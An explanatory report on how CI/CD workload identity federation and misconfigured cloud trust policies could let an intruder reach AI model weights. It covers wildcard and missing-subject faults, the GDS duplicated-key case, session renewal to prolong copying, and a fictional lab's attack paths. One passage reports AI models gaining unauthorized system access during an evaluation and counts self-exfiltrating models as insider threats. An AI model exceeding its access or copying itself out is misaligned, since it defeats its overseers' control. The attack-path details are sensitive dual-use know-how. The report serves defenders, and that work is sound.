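# Workload Identity Federation and CI/CD Trust as Routes to AI Model Weights

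## Model weights, cloud roles and the automated systems that can reach them

With workload identity federation, a cloud provider accepts another system's signed statement of a program's identity instead of a password or stored key. Companies use it mainly to connect their cloud accounts to CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery), the automated systems that build, test and deploy code when it changes. AI developers build software in much the same way as other companies, but their cloud accounts also hold trained models, stored as files that an intruder could copy and run elsewhere. Any method of giving a program access to those accounts is a possible route to the files.

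### What weights are and where they sit

A trained model consists of an architecture, which is a fairly short description of how the computation runs, and weights, which are the billions or trillions of numbers set during training. Nearly everything the model can do depends on the weights.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), from the American research organization, explains why a copy of the weights is worth so much. Whoever trains a leading model must gather the data, work out the algorithms and pay for the computing. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights, and enough computing to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).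 These figures are from 2024, but the gap between training and running costs is so wide that later price changes hardly affect the comparison.

A developer also loses control of a stolen model and cannot recall it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, noted in a May 2025 report on its security safeguards that a thief could run a model on outside machines, beyond the company's monitoring. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

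Developers commonly keep weights in object storage, a cloud service that stores files in named containers called buckets and sends them over the network to any caller with permission. A large model's weights take up terabytes. Training also produces checkpoints, copies of the weights saved along the way, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as valuable as the finished model.

The storage service encrypts each file before writing it to disk. A separate key management service holds the encryption key and has its own list of permitted users, called the key policy. A developer that controls its own key can require readers to have two permissions, one for the file and one for the key. This makes a stolen disk unreadable and stops an intruder who can access only the bucket. It does not stop an identity that holds both permissions, because the cloud automatically decrypts the file for it, or an identity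 that can rewrite the key policy. The bucket and its keys are therefore a single target, and the term "weight storage" covers both.

### Accounts, roles and temporary credentials

The terms here come from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure have close equivalents under other names. An account holds storage, machines and permissions, and other accounts have no access to it until someone grants it. A large developer may run dozens of accounts, and it makes sense to keep the weights in one that few people use.

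People and programs do much of their work in a cloud account through roles. A role is an identity that belongs to no particular person or program, and whoever takes it on receives its permissions temporarily. Each role has a permission policy, which determines what it can do, such as read one storage bucket, and a trust policy, which determines who may take it on.

A reviewer can easily find a role's permission policy reasonable for a deployment system and miss that its trust policy admits hundreds of programs unrelated to deployment. The permission policy can also allow the role to take on another role, perhaps in a different account. Through this process, called role chaining, a role that looks harmless can give access to a powerful one.

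An identity in one AWS account can take on a role in another only if its own permissions allow the request and the role's trust policy allows that identity. A build job that runs outside the cloud and uses federation has no AWS permissions to check, so its access to the role depends only on the trust policy.

A program takes on a role by obtaining its temporary credentials, which are secret strings that the program attaches to its requests and that typically expire after about an hour. Until then, anyone who holds them can act as the role, unless the developer has added another condition, such as requiring requests to come from a permitted network. Temporary credentials are safer than a permanent key, which can sit forgotten in a file for years. But expiry does less to protect weights, because a single large cloud machine can transfer data at 10 gigabits per second, which moves a terabyte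 in about 13 minutes.

Another defense is to limit how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. For researchers who need to run arbitrary code on weights, RAND suggested an environment whose total output stays below, for example, 1 percent of the weights' size per year. Anthropic has introduced preliminary limits on traffic leaving the environments where it keeps its weights. But a role that reads the storage bucket directly may bypass those environments, so such a limit works only if it covers every route to the storage.

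### Why a build job needs cloud access

Suppose an engineer changes a few lines in the program that answers users' requests and uploads the change to the company's repository, the shared store of the code and its history, on GitHub. A CI provider, in this case GitHub's own service GitHub Actions, then starts a build job, which is one automated run of steps that execute code and can run unattended. The machine that executes them, the runner, downloads the repository, installs the outside libraries the program depends on, runs the tests and packages the result. A later step may replace the old version on the live servers.

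Those later steps need cloud access because the job has to put the packaged program where the servers can fetch it, then tell them to switch to it. At an AI developer, some jobs may handle weights directly, for instance to test a new checkpoint or convert it to the format the serving software uses. Many companies also let build jobs manage their cloud accounts. Engineers describe the machines, networks and permissions they want in text files, and a job changes the account to match. Such a job must be able to change permissions, which makes its identity one of the most powerful in the company.

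The older way to give a job this access was to create a permanent cloud key and paste it into the CI provider's settings. With federation, the job presents an identity token, a short-lived signed statement describing the job, and receives a role's temporary credentials in return. This leaves no stored key to steal, but someone still has to decide which jobs the trust policy should admit. That is harder than it looks, because a job runs the code in its repository and any code its libraries bring in. Anyone who can influence that code can potentially act through the job's role.

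### Weight theft as a security problem

RAND did much to define the theft of model weights as a distinct security problem and to supply the terms for discussing it. Its interim report appeared in 2023 and the full study in 2024, drawing on interviews with experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. The study lists 38 attack vectors and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 can likely withstand amateurs, and one at SL3 can likely withstand criminal syndicates and insiders. SL5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

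Several of the 38 vectors cover automated trust between systems, though none is specific to it. They include faulty configuration, less secure alternative authentication methods, privilege escalation, and vendors with access to information. At SL2, RAND recommends that an organization keep a record of what each person, machine, role and running program can access, and regularly remove permissions that are no longer needed. RAND also treats any code or configuration file that affects the system's security as sensitive, which would include the text files that build jobs use to manage a cloud. At SL3, it recommends that no third-party service have access to the weights.

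Other controls fit people better than programs. For example, SL2 calls for a hardware security key, a small device the user must have at hand, whenever someone accesses a sensitive asset after a short pause, but a build job has no one present to use the key.

Anthropic's 2025 report is uneven in the same way. The company named attacks on build systems, misconfigured cloud resources and privilege escalation among the threats it had considered. To protect its code, it now requires cryptographically signed changes in sensitive repositories, with additional reviews in some cases, and it described a build pipeline that verifies signatures. A central protection for the weights is two-party control, in which an employee who needs access authenticates with a physical key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval for a limited period of access. A serving cluster that loads weights automatically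 cannot follow that procedure, so some other rule has to govern its access. Anthropic summarized many of its controls only at a high level and may well have such rules.

The most demanding proposal so far is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft that security staff from several AI companies helped to shape. It does give machines strong identities, but those machines are accelerators, the chips that run the models. Each must prove its identity and configuration using secrets anchored in the hardware. The weights sit in enclaves on a network with no outside connections, and only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) takes a similar approach, with strict partitions and one-way data links.

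An outside CI provider cannot reach an enclave like that, so most routes through federation would disappear. But an intruder who controlled the system that tests and signs the code could still choose what runs next to the weights.

Current practice lags behind. On December 5, 2026, Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relayed a Financial Times report that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, said that neither company fully met that level. She recommended, among other measures, isolating their systems from external networks, which suggests that the systems are at best partly isolated today. Until that changes, it matters a good deal which outside systems their cloud accounts trust.

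### The permission graph

A permission graph shows defenders how separate grants of access combine. Its nodes are identities (people, roles, build jobs, vendors) and resources such as buckets and keys. An arrow, or edge, from an identity to a resource means that the identity can read the resource. An edge from one identity to another, which security engineers call a trust edge, means that the first can obtain the second's access. An attack path is a sequence of edges from an intruder's starting point to the target, here weight storage.

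The graph is useful mainly for finding indirect permissions, since direct ones are easy to list. If a program can take on role A, role A can take on role B, and role B can read a bucket, then the program can read the bucket, even though no single policy mentions both. A role that can't read a file but can change who may read it can grant itself access, so the graph also needs an edge from that role to the file. Once the edges are in place, a computer can find every identity with a path to the weights by starting there and following the edges backwards.

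An edge shows only that the policies allow a step, not how difficult the step would be in practice or whether it would set off an alarm.

Many paths begin with an external principal, an identity outside the developer's cloud accounts that can obtain access inside them. The intruder at the start of a path may be an AI model. Thiergart and colleagues count models that try to copy themselves out as a form of insider threat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. They reached the internet because an outside test environment was misconfigured. The graph is the same for human and AI intruders, because any intruder that reaches an edge's starting node can follow that edge.

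### Example Lab

A fictional AI developer, Example Lab, makes the problem concrete. Its GitHub organization, example-lab, contains 400 repositories, and its weights sit in a dedicated cloud account. Four roles matter:

| Role | Who can take it on | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy role | A build job from any repository in example-lab | Release software; take on the infrastructure role |
| Infrastructure role, in the account that holds the weights | The deploy role | Change the storage's permissions and the key policy |
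| Audit role | A security vendor | Read and decrypt stored objects |
| Weight-reader role | A serving cluster in a second cloud | Read and decrypt the weights |

The deploy role's trust policy contains the condition "repo:example-lab/*". The asterisk matches any text, so the condition accepts a job from every repository whose name begins with "example-lab/". Whoever wrote it presumably wanted to avoid editing the policy each time a team created a repository. But the 400 matching repositories include the documentation website and some abandoned demos as well as the production code.

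An intruder who can alter what the documentation website's build job executes can make the job assume the deploy role, and from there the infrastructure role. The infrastructure role has no permission to read the weights, but it can change the storage permissions and the key policy so that it, or another identity, can read and decrypt them. An administrator who lists the roles that can currently read the weights will see only the audit role and the weight-reader role, not the website's repository or the other 399.

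The vendor's path is shorter. Example Lab hired the company to look for security problems and gave its audit role access to everything so that the inspection would be thorough. An intruder in the vendor's systems, which Example Lab cannot monitor, would only need to take on that role. The arrangement also breaks RAND's SL3 rule against third-party access.

The serving cluster is different because it needs to read the weights to run the model for users. Example Lab cannot remove that permission without shutting down the service. It can only make sure that nothing else in the second cloud can assume the role.

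RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorized access to weights, and some wanted the number in the low tens. Example Lab could meet that target and still be badly exposed, because everyone who can change what a build job runs in any of the 400 repositories has a path to the weights, and the list of authorized people would leave them out.

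## How a build job exchanges an identity token for cloud credentials

A build job that uses federation has no stored cloud key, so it must obtain credentials while it runs. GitHub has offered a way to do this since 2021, according to Datadog Security Labs' *No keys attached* (2023). It relies on OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for signed identity statements that many "sign in with Google" buttons also use. AWS still documents its side of the exchange mainly as a way for users of mobile and web apps to reach AWS. In this case, the build job takes the place of the user, with GitHub instead of Google as the identity provider.

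### The exchange between GitHub Actions and AWS

An administrator first registers GitHub as an identity provider in the AWS account, entering the address of GitHub's issuer, the service that signs the tokens. AWS downloads the issuer's public keys from that address and uses them to check signatures. The administrator also creates a role whose trust policy names the provider. After that, each job goes through the same steps:

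1. The workflow file, which defines the job and sits in the repository, contains the setting `id-token: write`. A job without it cannot request an identity token. Despite its name, the setting gives the job no permission to write to anything, as GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* explains.
2. GitHub gives the runner a web address and a temporary password for requesting tokens. A step in the job uses them to ask for a token and names the audience, meaning the service that will receive it.
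3. GitHub's issuer fills in the claims, signs the token with its private key and returns it to the job.
4. The job sends the token to AWS's Security Token Service, along with the name of the role it wants and a label for the session.
5. AWS checks the signature, the issuer, the audience and the expiry time, then compares the claims with the conditions in the role's trust policy. If any check fails, the job gets an error.
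6. If they all pass, AWS returns the role's temporary credentials: an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token.

According to AWS's manual page *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, the request in step 4 needs no AWS credentials, so anyone on the internet can send one. Role names and account numbers are not secret and often appear in public workflow files, so the trust policy alone has to keep strangers out.

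The job can also request a shorter session than the role allows, or attach a policy that narrows the session's permissions. Both are sensible precautions in case the credentials leak later. They do not restrain an intruder who controls the job, because the intruder can send a request without them.

### What the token contains

The token is a JSON Web Token, which has three parts: a header that identifies the signing key and algorithm, the claims, and the signature. Anyone who obtains the token can read its claims and can present it until it expires.

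Suppose Example Lab gives the repository for its inference server, the program that answers users' requests, a role of its own. A shortened set of claims for one of its jobs might look like this, leaving out the https prefix on the issuer's address:

```json
{
  "iss": "token.actions.githubusercontent.com",
  "sub": "repo:example-lab/inference-server:ref:refs/heads/main",
  "aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
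  "nbf": 1796428200,
  "iat": 1796428800,
  "exp": 1796429100,
  "jti": "example-token-id",
  "repository_id": "456789",
  "event_name": "push",
  "runner_environment": "github-hosted"
}
```

| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| iss | The issuer, here GitHub's token service |
| sub | The subject, which names the repository and, in this case, the branch |
| aud | The audience the job asked for |
| nbf, iat, exp | The earliest time of use, the time of issue and the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
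| jti | An identifier unique to this token |
| repository_id | A number that stays the same if the owner renames the repository |
| event_name | The event that started the run, here an upload of code |
| runner_environment | Whether GitHub or the repository's owner operates the runner |

This token expires 300 seconds after issue, as does the sample in GitHub's *OpenID Connect*. It needs to last only long enough for the job to complete the exchange, and the credentials the job receives have a separate, much longer lifetime.

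Most trust policies depend on the subject claim, which GitHub assembles from facts about the run. If the job uses an environment (a named deployment target that can have its own protection rules), the subject ends with the environment's name. Otherwise, it ends with "pull_request" if a pull request (a proposal to merge code) triggered the job, or with the branch or tag if something else did. Adding an environment to a job therefore changes its subject, and a policy that expects a branch name will reject the job.

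The format also differs for repositories created after July 15, 2026, and for older ones once their owners rename or transfer them. In these cases, GitHub adds permanent numbers to the owner and repository names, as in "repo:example-lab@123456/inference-server@456789". A policy written for the old format will not match the new one.

The audience is much weaker evidence of identity, because the job chooses it. Any job in any GitHub repository can request a token with the audience "sts.amazonaws.com". The audience check instead prevents a service from taking a token that was meant for it and presenting that token to AWS.

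### A correct trust policy

The role for the inference server could have this trust policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
    "Principal": {
      "Federated": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:oidc-provider/token.actions.githubusercontent.com"
    },
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:example-lab/inference-server:ref:refs/heads/main",
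        "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

"Version" is the version of AWS's policy language, not the date of the policy. "Statement" holds the rules, and this policy has only one. "Effect" allows the operation listed in "Action", which is exchanging an outside token for the role's credentials. "Principal" identifies the provider that the administrator registered in account 111122223333.

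Everything under "Condition" must hold. Each line combines the provider's name with a claim and gives the value that AWS requires. "StringEquals" requires an exact match, so this policy admits jobs that run from the main branch of one repository and rejects jobs from other branches or pull requests. "StringLike" allows wildcards, such as the asterisk that opened Example Lab's deploy role to 400 repositories.

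Until recently, AWS could check few of GitHub's claims besides the subject and audience. AWS (2026) announced in February that trust policies could also check some others, which now include the repository's permanent ID number, the branch and the environment. Engineers may be slow to find out, because GitHub still states in its AWS setup guide that AWS does not support custom claims.

### Google Cloud

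In Google Cloud, an administrator creates a workload identity pool, which groups outside identities, and adds a provider to represent the outside issuer. Google Cloud's *Workload Identity Federation* describes two important settings on the provider. The attribute mapping copies claims from the token into Google's own fields, of which only "google.subject" is required. The attribute condition is a logical test that a token must pass before Google accepts it.

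For GitHub, the usual mapping copies the subject claim unchanged, and the basic condition checks who owns the repository. Adapted from Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with deployment pipelines*, Example Lab's settings would be:

```text
google.subject = assertion.sub
assertion.repository_owner == 'example-lab'
```

The first line is the mapping and the second is the condition. In both, "assertion" refers to the incoming token. The condition accepts jobs from every repository in the organization. This is less alarming than it would be in an AWS trust policy, because an accepted job has no permissions until an administrator grants them in a second step, either to one subject or to all identities that share an attribute.

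Google offers two ways to make that grant. With direct access, which it recommends, the administrator adds the outside identity to the permissions of the resource. For example, the administrator could list the main branch of example-lab/inference-server as a reader of a storage bucket. With service account impersonation, the administrator lets the outside identity act as a service account, Google's kind of identity for programs, and gives the service account access to the bucket. Some Google services support only the second method.

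Direct access is easier to review because the build job appears in the bucket's permissions. With impersonation, the reviewer sees a service account there instead and has to look up separately who can act as it.

The exchange resembles the one in AWS. The job presents GitHub's token and receives a Google token, which it uses directly or exchanges for a service account's token. The audience check is stricter by default, because Google Cloud requires the token to contain the full address of the specific provider. A token with the usual AWS audience value would pass the audience check in any AWS account that accepts that value.

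Google warns that changing the mapping can change who has access, even if the permissions on the bucket and the service account stay the same. For example, if an administrator replaced the full subject with something less specific, several jobs could share an identity that previously belonged to one. A permission graph of a Google Cloud system should therefore treat the right to edit a provider as a possible route to everything the provider's identities can access.

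Google also advises against granting access to all members of a pool. The pool may contain three trusted jobs when the administrator makes the grant, and 50 a year later.

### Microsoft Entra

Microsoft's *Workload identity federation* describes how an administrator creates an identity for the outside program in Entra, Azure's identity service. The identity is either an app registration or a managed identity, and the administrator attaches a federated identity credential to it. This credential records which outside tokens to accept, mainly by issuer, subject and audience, and contains no secret. A job whose token matches receives an access token for the identity, and the administrator decides separately what that identity can do in Azure.

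The ordinary form of this record does not support wildcard conditions such as "repo:example-lab/*", because Microsoft requires all three values to match those in the token exactly. This adds administration, since each app or managed identity can have only 20 such records. Example Lab would need 400 records, spread across at least 20 identities, to cover one branch in each of its repositories.

Microsoft has responded with flexible credentials, in which a matching expression replaces the exact subject. This removes much of the work of naming each subject in full, but also the protection that requirement provided.

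### Stored keys compared with federation

Datadog Security Labs cited earlier research that found that long-lived credentials, such as stored keys, were among the most common causes of cloud data breaches. Avirneni explains several reasons in *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025). Companies tended to give the keys broad permissions and reuse them across repositories, which made it hard to tell which job had done what. Replacing a key meant changing it by hand in every pipeline that used it. Copies also remained in logs and command histories.

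A thief who copies a long-term key from a build system can use it from anywhere, without accessing that system again. AWS now strongly recommends that applications outside its cloud use federation instead of storing long-term credentials.

Federation removes the stored cloud key, but an intruder whose code runs inside an admitted job can request an identity token just as easily as they could have read the key. With federation, though, the intruder loses access some time after losing control of the job. Federation is a much bigger improvement against someone who finds an old log file or breaks into the CI provider's store of secrets, because there is no lasting cloud key to find.

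In exchange, the developer depends on the trust policy being right. Outsiders can exploit a faulty condition in the policy as soon as it takes effect, without stealing anything first, whereas a stored key with excessive permissions does no harm until someone obtains it.

Engineers also have little reason to reread a trust policy, because it never expires and deployments keep working even if it admits too many jobs. They notice a policy that is too narrow at once because a build fails. Avirneni observes that subject claims break when teams restructure their pipelines, and that policies become harder to manage as the number of repositories grows. An engineer with a broken release may well fix it by widening the condition, and nothing will prompt anyone to narrow it later.

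Rereading the source file may not reveal a missing check either. In 2023 Datadog Security Labs found a UK government role whose source file appeared to check both the subject and the audience, but the policy that reached AWS checked only the audience.

AWS now refuses to save a GitHub trust policy that has no condition on the subject, or one whose subject condition is only a wildcard. According to AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)*, this check happens when someone creates or updates the policy. Datadog Security Labs noted in June 2025 that existing faulty roles remained open.

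Avirneni goes further and proposes replacing CI providers' tokens with identities based on SPIFFE, an open standard. With SPIFFE, software on the runner's machine inspects a program before issuing its identity, for example by checking the program's location or a fingerprint of its container image. This could provide better evidence of what is running. But Avirneni's sample AWS policy for SPIFFE has the same structure as one for GitHub, with a different subject, so someone still has to write the policy correctly.

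Federation still protects weights better than stored keys do, mainly because its failures are easier to find. A developer can list and check every trust policy in its own accounts, but it cannot list the copies of a leaked key.

### Whether short sessions protect weights

Short-lived credentials would be a strong defense if they expired before a thief could finish copying a model. A model with one trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it would take about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, assuming the connection runs at full speed throughout.

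AWS sessions obtained with an identity token last one hour by default. The minimum is 15 minutes and the maximum 12 hours. In those times a thief could copy the following amounts:

| Session length | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.11 TB (6% of the model) | 1.1 TB (56%) |
| 1 hour | 0.45 TB (23%) | 4.5 TB (the whole model, twice over) |
| 12 hours | 5.4 TB (the whole model, more than twice over) | 54 TB (27 copies) |

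So the default session is too short for the slower connection and more than long enough for the faster one. Developers often store a model at one byte per parameter when serving it to users. Doing that here halves the copying times, and the faster copy then fits within even the shortest session.

The thief may not need to finish copying within one session, because a job that is still running can request another identity token and exchange it for new credentials. Datadog Security Labs tested the first step, keeping a job alive and fetching a new identity token whenever the old one expired. Object storage lets a reader fetch a file in pieces, so a thief could resume the copy where the previous session ended. A thief who renewed the credentials just before a six-hour job ended would have access for nearly seven hours, enough to copy about 3 terabytes at the slower speed.

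That total includes time after the job has ended. AWS credentials expire after a set time, whether or not the job is still running, although GitHub describes them as available only for the duration of the job. If a three-minute job obtains a default one-hour session near its start, the credentials remain usable for almost an hour after the job finishes, including on a machine with a much faster connection than the runner's.

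Administrators have limited power to shorten the session. They can set a role's maximum session length to between 1 and 12 hours, but a session is shorter than that maximum only if the job requests it. AWS says its "sts:DurationSeconds" policy condition does not apply to requests to take on a role, so administrators cannot use it to enforce a lower limit.

Short sessions still help when a thief finds the credentials after they expire, for instance in a log the next day. A developer could make them more effective by limiting how fast data can leave the storage and raising an alarm when one job opens many sessions. These measures do little to limit what a thief can do with Example Lab's infrastructure role, which a build job reaches through the deploy role. AWS limits such chained sessions to one hour, but rewriting the storage permissions and key policy takes seconds, and the changes remain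 after the session expires.

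## Trust policies that admit the wrong build jobs

Most faults in GitHub trust policies are in the condition on the subject claim, and they differ mainly in how many people they let in. Suppose Example Lab wants only the main branch of its inference-server repository to take on a certain role. The table starts with the correct condition and gets looser with each row:

| Condition on the subject | Who can get a job admitted |
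|---|---|
| `repo:example-lab/inference-server:ref:refs/heads/main` | People who can change the main branch of that repository |
| `repo:example-lab/inference-server:*` | People who can start a job from any branch, tag or pull request there |
| `repo:example-lab/*` | People who can start a job in any of the 400 repositories |
| `repo:example-lab*` | All of these, plus anyone who registers an owner name that begins with "example-lab" |
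| None | Anyone with a GitHub account |

### No subject condition

The worst policy in the table can look finished, because it does contain a condition:

```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com"
  }
}
```

This checks only the audience, which any job on GitHub can request, so AWS would give the role's credentials to a stranger's job as readily as to one of Example Lab's. The corrected policy has a second line under "StringEquals", which checks the subject:

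```json
"token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": "repo:example-lab/inference-server:ref:refs/heads/main"
```

The audience check is not enough for GitHub tokens. Engineers understandably expected it to be, because it works for apps that use "sign in with Google". Google gives each app its own ID, which appears in the token as the audience, and AWS tells developers to check it because a match shows that the request came from their app. GitHub issues no such ID. Example Lab could make up its own audience value, but this would work only while no outsider knew it.

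Other vendors differ in whether they give each customer a separate audience or issuer address. *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reviewed the documentation of more than twenty vendors whose services connect to AWS this way. Some give each customer a separate value, which keeps other customers out. But env0, which runs infrastructure deployments, uses one random-looking string as the audience for all its customers. Microsoft Defender's issuer address and audience also look unique to the customer but are the same for everyone, so the condition that keeps other customers out is the one on the session name. An engineer can't tell whether a value is shared by looking at it and has to read the vendor's documentation.

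### The Government Digital Service case

A subject check can also disappear between the engineer's file and AWS. In May 2023 Datadog Security Labs found that this had happened at the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the UK government's website, GOV.UK. GDS managed the role with Terraform, a widely used tool that turns text files into cloud settings. With Example Lab's names substituted, the condition in its file looked like this:

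```hcl
"Condition" : {
  "StringEquals" : {
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub" : "repo:example-lab/inference-server:ref:refs/heads/main"
  },
  "StringEquals" : {
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud" : "sts.amazonaws.com"
  }
}
```

The policy contains both checks with the right values, but "StringEquals" appears twice in the same block. Terraform's language allows duplicate names but keeps only the last entry, so it dropped the subject check without a warning. Putting both claims under a single "StringEquals", as in the corrected policy above, fixes this.

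The role belonged to a job that copied GDS's GitHub repositories, including private ones, into AWS CodeCommit, a code-hosting service. The role could read and write every CodeCommit repository in the account. Datadog's researchers assumed the role from their own GitHub job and confirmed that they could read private code. They pointed out that an intruder could also have added malicious Terraform code to the copies and gained access to any infrastructure later built from them.

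GDS thought the danger was less immediate because the copies were only a backup, and changing them would not have altered GOV.UK's applications straight away. It accepted that an intruder might have altered the applications if staff had restored code from the backup, for example to make an urgent release during a major GitHub outage.

Datadog reported the fault on May 9, and GDS fixed it in under 26 hours. GDS also removed the role's permission to read the repositories, which the job did not need because it only uploaded copies. Staff reviewed the audit logs to confirm that nobody had exploited the fault, then checked the exposed repositories for sensitive data.

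Other organizations probably made the same mistake. Wiz's *A security community success story of mitigating a misconfiguration* reports that one of the top web search results for instructions on connecting GitHub to AWS was a tutorial containing the duplicated key. The tutorial's author corrected it immediately, but the correction didn't help readers who had already copied it. HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, published a security bulletin, started work on a warning and released rules for detecting the error.

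### Wildcards in the wrong place

The difference between `repo:example-lab*` and `repo:example-lab/*` is one slash. Without it, the asterisk can also match the rest of a longer owner name, such as "example-labs" or "example-lab-tools", which a stranger can register if nobody else has. Rezonate's *From GitHub to Account Takeover* (2023), from an identity security company, illustrates the fault with its own name: a policy meant for the organization "rezonate" would also admit one called "rezonateX". If Example Lab really does want to admit all its repositories, the correction is short:

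```text
Faulty:     repo:example-lab*
Corrected:  repo:example-lab/*
```

GitHub (2026) adds permanent ID numbers in its new subject format, which may make this mistake more tempting. The pattern `repo:example-lab/*` rejects jobs that use the new format, and an engineer can get the failing builds working again by deleting the slash, because the resulting pattern matches both formats. The safe fix is to list two patterns, `repo:example-lab/*` and `repo:example-lab@123456/*`.

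The first version of the new format also had a similar-name problem that even an exact condition did not prevent. *Sleeper Squats* (2026), by the software security company BoostSecurity, describes how GitHub originally joined the name and number with a hyphen, as in "example-lab-123456". Owner names can contain hyphens, so a stranger could register an organization with exactly that name. If that organization still used the old format, its jobs would have had the same subject as the real Example Lab's jobs in the new format. BoostSecurity reported this on April 24, 2026, the day after the launch, and GitHub withdrew the feature about an hour later. GitHub later restored it with the @ sign, which owner names cannot contain. BoostSecurity knew of no evidence that anyone had been harmed.

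With the slash in place, `repo:example-lab/*` keeps strangers out but admits the whole company. BoostSecurity's *Weak GitHub OIDC Claim Verification* notes that any member who can write to a single repository can run a workflow that takes on the role. It advises giving such a role minimal permissions. That seems a reasonable compromise for a role that can only download a shared software library. It is a bad one for Example Lab's deploy role, which leads to the weights through the infrastructure role. If only two repositories release software, the policy should name those two:

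```json
"StringEquals": {
  "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
  "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub": [
    "repo:example-lab/inference-server:ref:refs/heads/main",
    "repo:example-lab/web-app:ref:refs/heads/main"
  ]
}
```

AWS accepts a token whose subject equals any value in the list. Two separate roles would be better still, because a shared role must have every permission that either repository needs.

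The pattern for a single repository, `repo:example-lab/inference-server:*`, is less worrying, and sample policies from both AWS and Datadog use this form. But it accepts jobs from any branch, including branches that no one has reviewed. Many companies require a second engineer to approve changes to the main branch but let anyone on the team create other branches. A team member, or an intruder with that person's password, could add a workflow file to an unreviewed branch and use it to assume the role. *Hardening AWS OIDC*, published by Terrateam, which sells deployment software, warns that a malicious pull request could do the same.

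Teams often choose this pattern because they want to run tests that need the cloud before they merge a change. They can do that with two roles:

```text
Faulty, one role for everything:  repo:example-lab/inference-server:*
Corrected, release role:          repo:example-lab/inference-server:ref:refs/heads/main
Corrected, test role:             repo:example-lab/inference-server:pull_request
```

The test role should have access to test data only, because the code that uses it has not been through review.

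A condition with no wildcard can also admit the wrong build jobs if it tests something that anyone can copy. GitHub lets owners choose which claims make up the subject, and an owner might reduce it to the name of an environment, such as "production". Anyone can then match it by creating an environment called "production" in their own repository and configuring the subject the same way. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS GitHub Actions OIDC authorization policies allow for unsafe claims*, which documents a rule in the company's code scanner, lists the workflow, environment and branch among the claims open to this abuse and recommends referring to a specific repository.

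### Google Cloud providers without an attribute condition

On Google Cloud the equivalent fault usually takes two mistakes, because accepting a token does not in itself grant any permissions. An administrator has to leave out the attribute condition, so that the provider accepts every repository on GitHub, and then grant access to the whole pool:

```text
Faulty
  Attribute condition:  none
  Bucket reader:        every identity in the pool

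Corrected
  Attribute condition:  assertion.repository_owner == 'example-lab'
  Bucket reader:        repo:example-lab/inference-server:ref:refs/heads/main
```

Rezonate advises administrators to look for service accounts that admit an entire pool in this way.

The corrected grant names one subject, so it would keep outsiders out even without the attribute condition. The condition protects against later grants that are too broad. For example, if an administrator gave access to every identity with the branch name "main", the grant would admit jobs from the main branch of every repository on GitHub without the condition. Google Cloud's *Best practices for using Workload Identity Federation* recommends attribute conditions for GitHub and any other identity provider that serves many customers.

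The suitable condition depends on the CI provider. Google Cloud suggests checking the numeric ID of the customer's group for GitLab, and the organization's ID for HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted version of Terraform. Azure DevOps needs no condition because each customer has its own issuer address.

Google Cloud now rejects at least some providers that lack a condition. In the forum post *GitHub and workload-identity-pools providers create-oidc INVALID_ARGUMENT error*, a user quotes the error Google Cloud returned when they tried to create a GitHub provider: the condition "must reference one of the provider's claims". A condition that checked only the branch would presumably satisfy that wording.

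The similar-name fault can also occur on Google Cloud, although Rezonate considered it impossible there because Google does not support wildcards. Attribute conditions are written in CEL, an expression language that can test how a piece of text begins, so a condition that tests whether the owner's name begins with "example-lab" has the same fault.

### How common the faults are

The best evidence is from 2023, when four groups of researchers, by Wiz's count, independently collected role names from public GitHub workflow files and tried to assume the roles from their own repositories.

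*Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations* (Rijal, Nipper and Emek) describes work by the security team at the dating company Tinder. The team expected to find one or two faulty roles but found several within hours. The most common fault was a missing subject check. Several of the roles belonged to AWS, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the fault. One was used to publish packaged code examples from AWS's documentation, and another, left over from an earlier version of the same workflow, was labeled "admin". AWS fixed them quickly.

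Rezonate tested about 1,500 AWS roles and Google service accounts that April. Dozens, or roughly a few percent, were open to anyone. Their owners included companies, non-profit organizations and many individuals. Testing for similar names was slower because the researchers had to register a new GitHub organization for each target. They tried only 20 organizations, chosen at random, and found one with the fault. That sample is too small for a precise estimate, and the true rate could be well below 1 percent or as high as a quarter.

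For a study published that July, Datadog researchers collected more than 500 role identifiers from more than 275 AWS accounts. They tested all of them and could take on "a number of" the roles, but did not say how many. The figure of 500 vulnerable roles in some later posts is roughly the number Datadog tested, not the number it found vulnerable.

All these samples came from public repositories. Companies' private workflow files may contain the same faults, but outsiders cannot count them. We can therefore infer little from these samples about AI developers, whose production code is mostly private.

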